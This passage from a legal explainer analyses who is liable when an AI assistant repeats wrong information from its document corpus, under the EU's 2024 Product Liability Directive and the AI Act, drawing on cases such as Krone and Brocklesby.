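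The EU Court of Justice took the narrower view in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper's health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, because the advice concerned horseradish and not the newspaper itself. The reader could still sue under national law on other grounds, such as the publisher's negligence.

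### Is a corpus more like a chart or a book?

On its own, the retailer's handbook resembles the mushroom book. It is prose written for a reader who can check the date on the cover, compare other pages and ask a colleague.

An assistant that answers from the handbook is more like a chart. It turns somebody else's text into a short instruction for one situation, and the retailer offers it so that customers can act without reading the original. The reasoning in *Brocklesby* fits such an assistant well, including the point that the publisher could have checked its source. A retailer can check more easily than Jeppesen could, since it wrote the handbook. The Munich judges reached a similar result by different reasoning when they treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement.

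An assistant's software and corpus are the same for everyone, as the chart was for every pilot, and one wrong passage can mislead a thousand people in the same way. The best argument against the comparison is that an assistant composes each answer for one customer, which looks more like a service. The comparison seems stronger for an assistant that advises on medicines or machinery. It would do little to help the kettle buyer, because strict liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial loss.

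### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and AI providers as manufacturers. Information is not a product under the directive, so its rules do not cover the content of media files or e-books. However, a computer file that controls a 3D printer is a product, because a mistake in the file passes directly into the object being printed.

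The new product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Member states must write them into national law, and in Germany they will cover apps, software and AI systems from that day (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

The directive itself contained an error about its starting date. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* notes that the 2024 text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to cover those marketed before that date. A product first marketed on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026" in May. An assistant that indexed the original but missed the one-page correction will still give the wrong date and cite the directive as its source.

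Liability is harder to settle when working software repeats a wrong document. The directive extends liability to a *related service*, a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. Its example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Such a service counts as a component of the product if the manufacturer supplies it or consents to its integration. Merely making a connection technically possible is not consent.

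Suppose the retailer's assistant recommends a cleaning agent for the kettle that gives off toxic gas, and a customer is injured. If the model invented the recommendation, she can argue that the software was unsafe. If it accurately repeated an old cleaning guide, the retailer will reply that the fault is in the information. She can answer that the assistant cannot give advice without the guides, just as a navigation system cannot work without traffic data.

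Her argument would be fairly strong for a live feed of product data supplied under a contract, and weaker for a folder of PDFs that someone uploaded once. This gives companies a slightly perverse incentive, because keeping their data current may create a liability that they would avoid with a static folder. No court has yet had a chance to rule on the argument.

Both the retailer and its software supplier might be liable. A company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its name on a product or has one made for it, so a shop that offers an assistant under its own brand may qualify. The supplier has a good defense if it only let the retailer upload documents and the retailer chose them. If the cleaning guide came with the kettle, the kettle's manufacturer may be liable too, because a product's instructions are relevant to whether it is defective.

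The rules cover only death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. They do not cover financial loss alone, so the kettle buyer could not use them to recover her postage, nor could a passenger in Moffatt's position use them to recover a fare.

The rules on evidence may help an injured customer as much as the definition of a product does. Under *Directive 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024), a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The retailer can contest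 these presumptions, but it may have little evidence for doing so without a log of the passages behind the answer.

### What contracts can change

A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to an injured person. If the retailer and its supplier are both liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and neither can reduce the claim by blaming the other. Warnings are not enough to make an unsafe product safe.

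Contracts still affect who ultimately bears the loss, because a company that has paid compensation can try to recover money from the others under national law. The directive lets a small software firm and a manufacturer that uses its software agree that the manufacturer won't try to recover money from the firm. A sensible contract for the retailer's assistant would follow the internal division by kind of error, with the retailer bearing losses from its own documents and the supplier bearing losses from software faults. The directive does not require this, and a retailer with little bargaining power may not get it.

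### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates data quality directly, but mostly for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An assistant that explains a shop's return period is not high-risk, so the Act mainly requires that the shop's customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

Suppose the retailer instead uses a system that ranks job applicants and looks up the company's hiring policy in a corpus. How the system uses the data determines which rules apply.

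| Data | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old applications used to adjust the model | Article 10: relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
| Testing data | Sample applications with approved rankings | Article 10: the same |
| Input data | The applicant's CV and the policy passages fetched for it | Article 26: relevant and sufficiently representative, if the deployer controls them |

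The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters. Retrieving a passage does not change the parameters, so a retrieval corpus is not training data and Article 10 does not cover it, unless the company also uses it to train or test the model. The Act defines input data as whatever the system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output. A retrieved passage fits this definition well.

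For a retrieval corpus, the Act therefore places the main data duty on the deployer, who usually chooses the documents. The duty is weak because Article 26 requires the data to be relevant and representative but does not mention accuracy. An outdated hiring policy is still relevant to hiring in the ordinary sense. A regulator could reasonably argue that a rule no longer in force isn't relevant to the system's purpose, but the text doesn't settle this.

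Other duties partly fill the gap. Providers must design high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Deployers must monitor them, suspend them if they present certain serious risks, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs could show which version of the policy the system used, if the provider designed the system to record it.

Article 25 turns a deployer into a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose. The retailer would take on a provider's duties, including those for training data, if it used its customer assistant to rank applicants. Adding documents to a product designed to accept them probably isn't a substantial modification, because the provider planned for it. The article also requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with component suppliers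 on the information and technical access the providers need, but it does not determine who pays for a wrong document.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. Until December 2027, if the system ranks an applicant under an outdated policy, she can use the GDPR to correct mistakes in her own details, but not in the policy.
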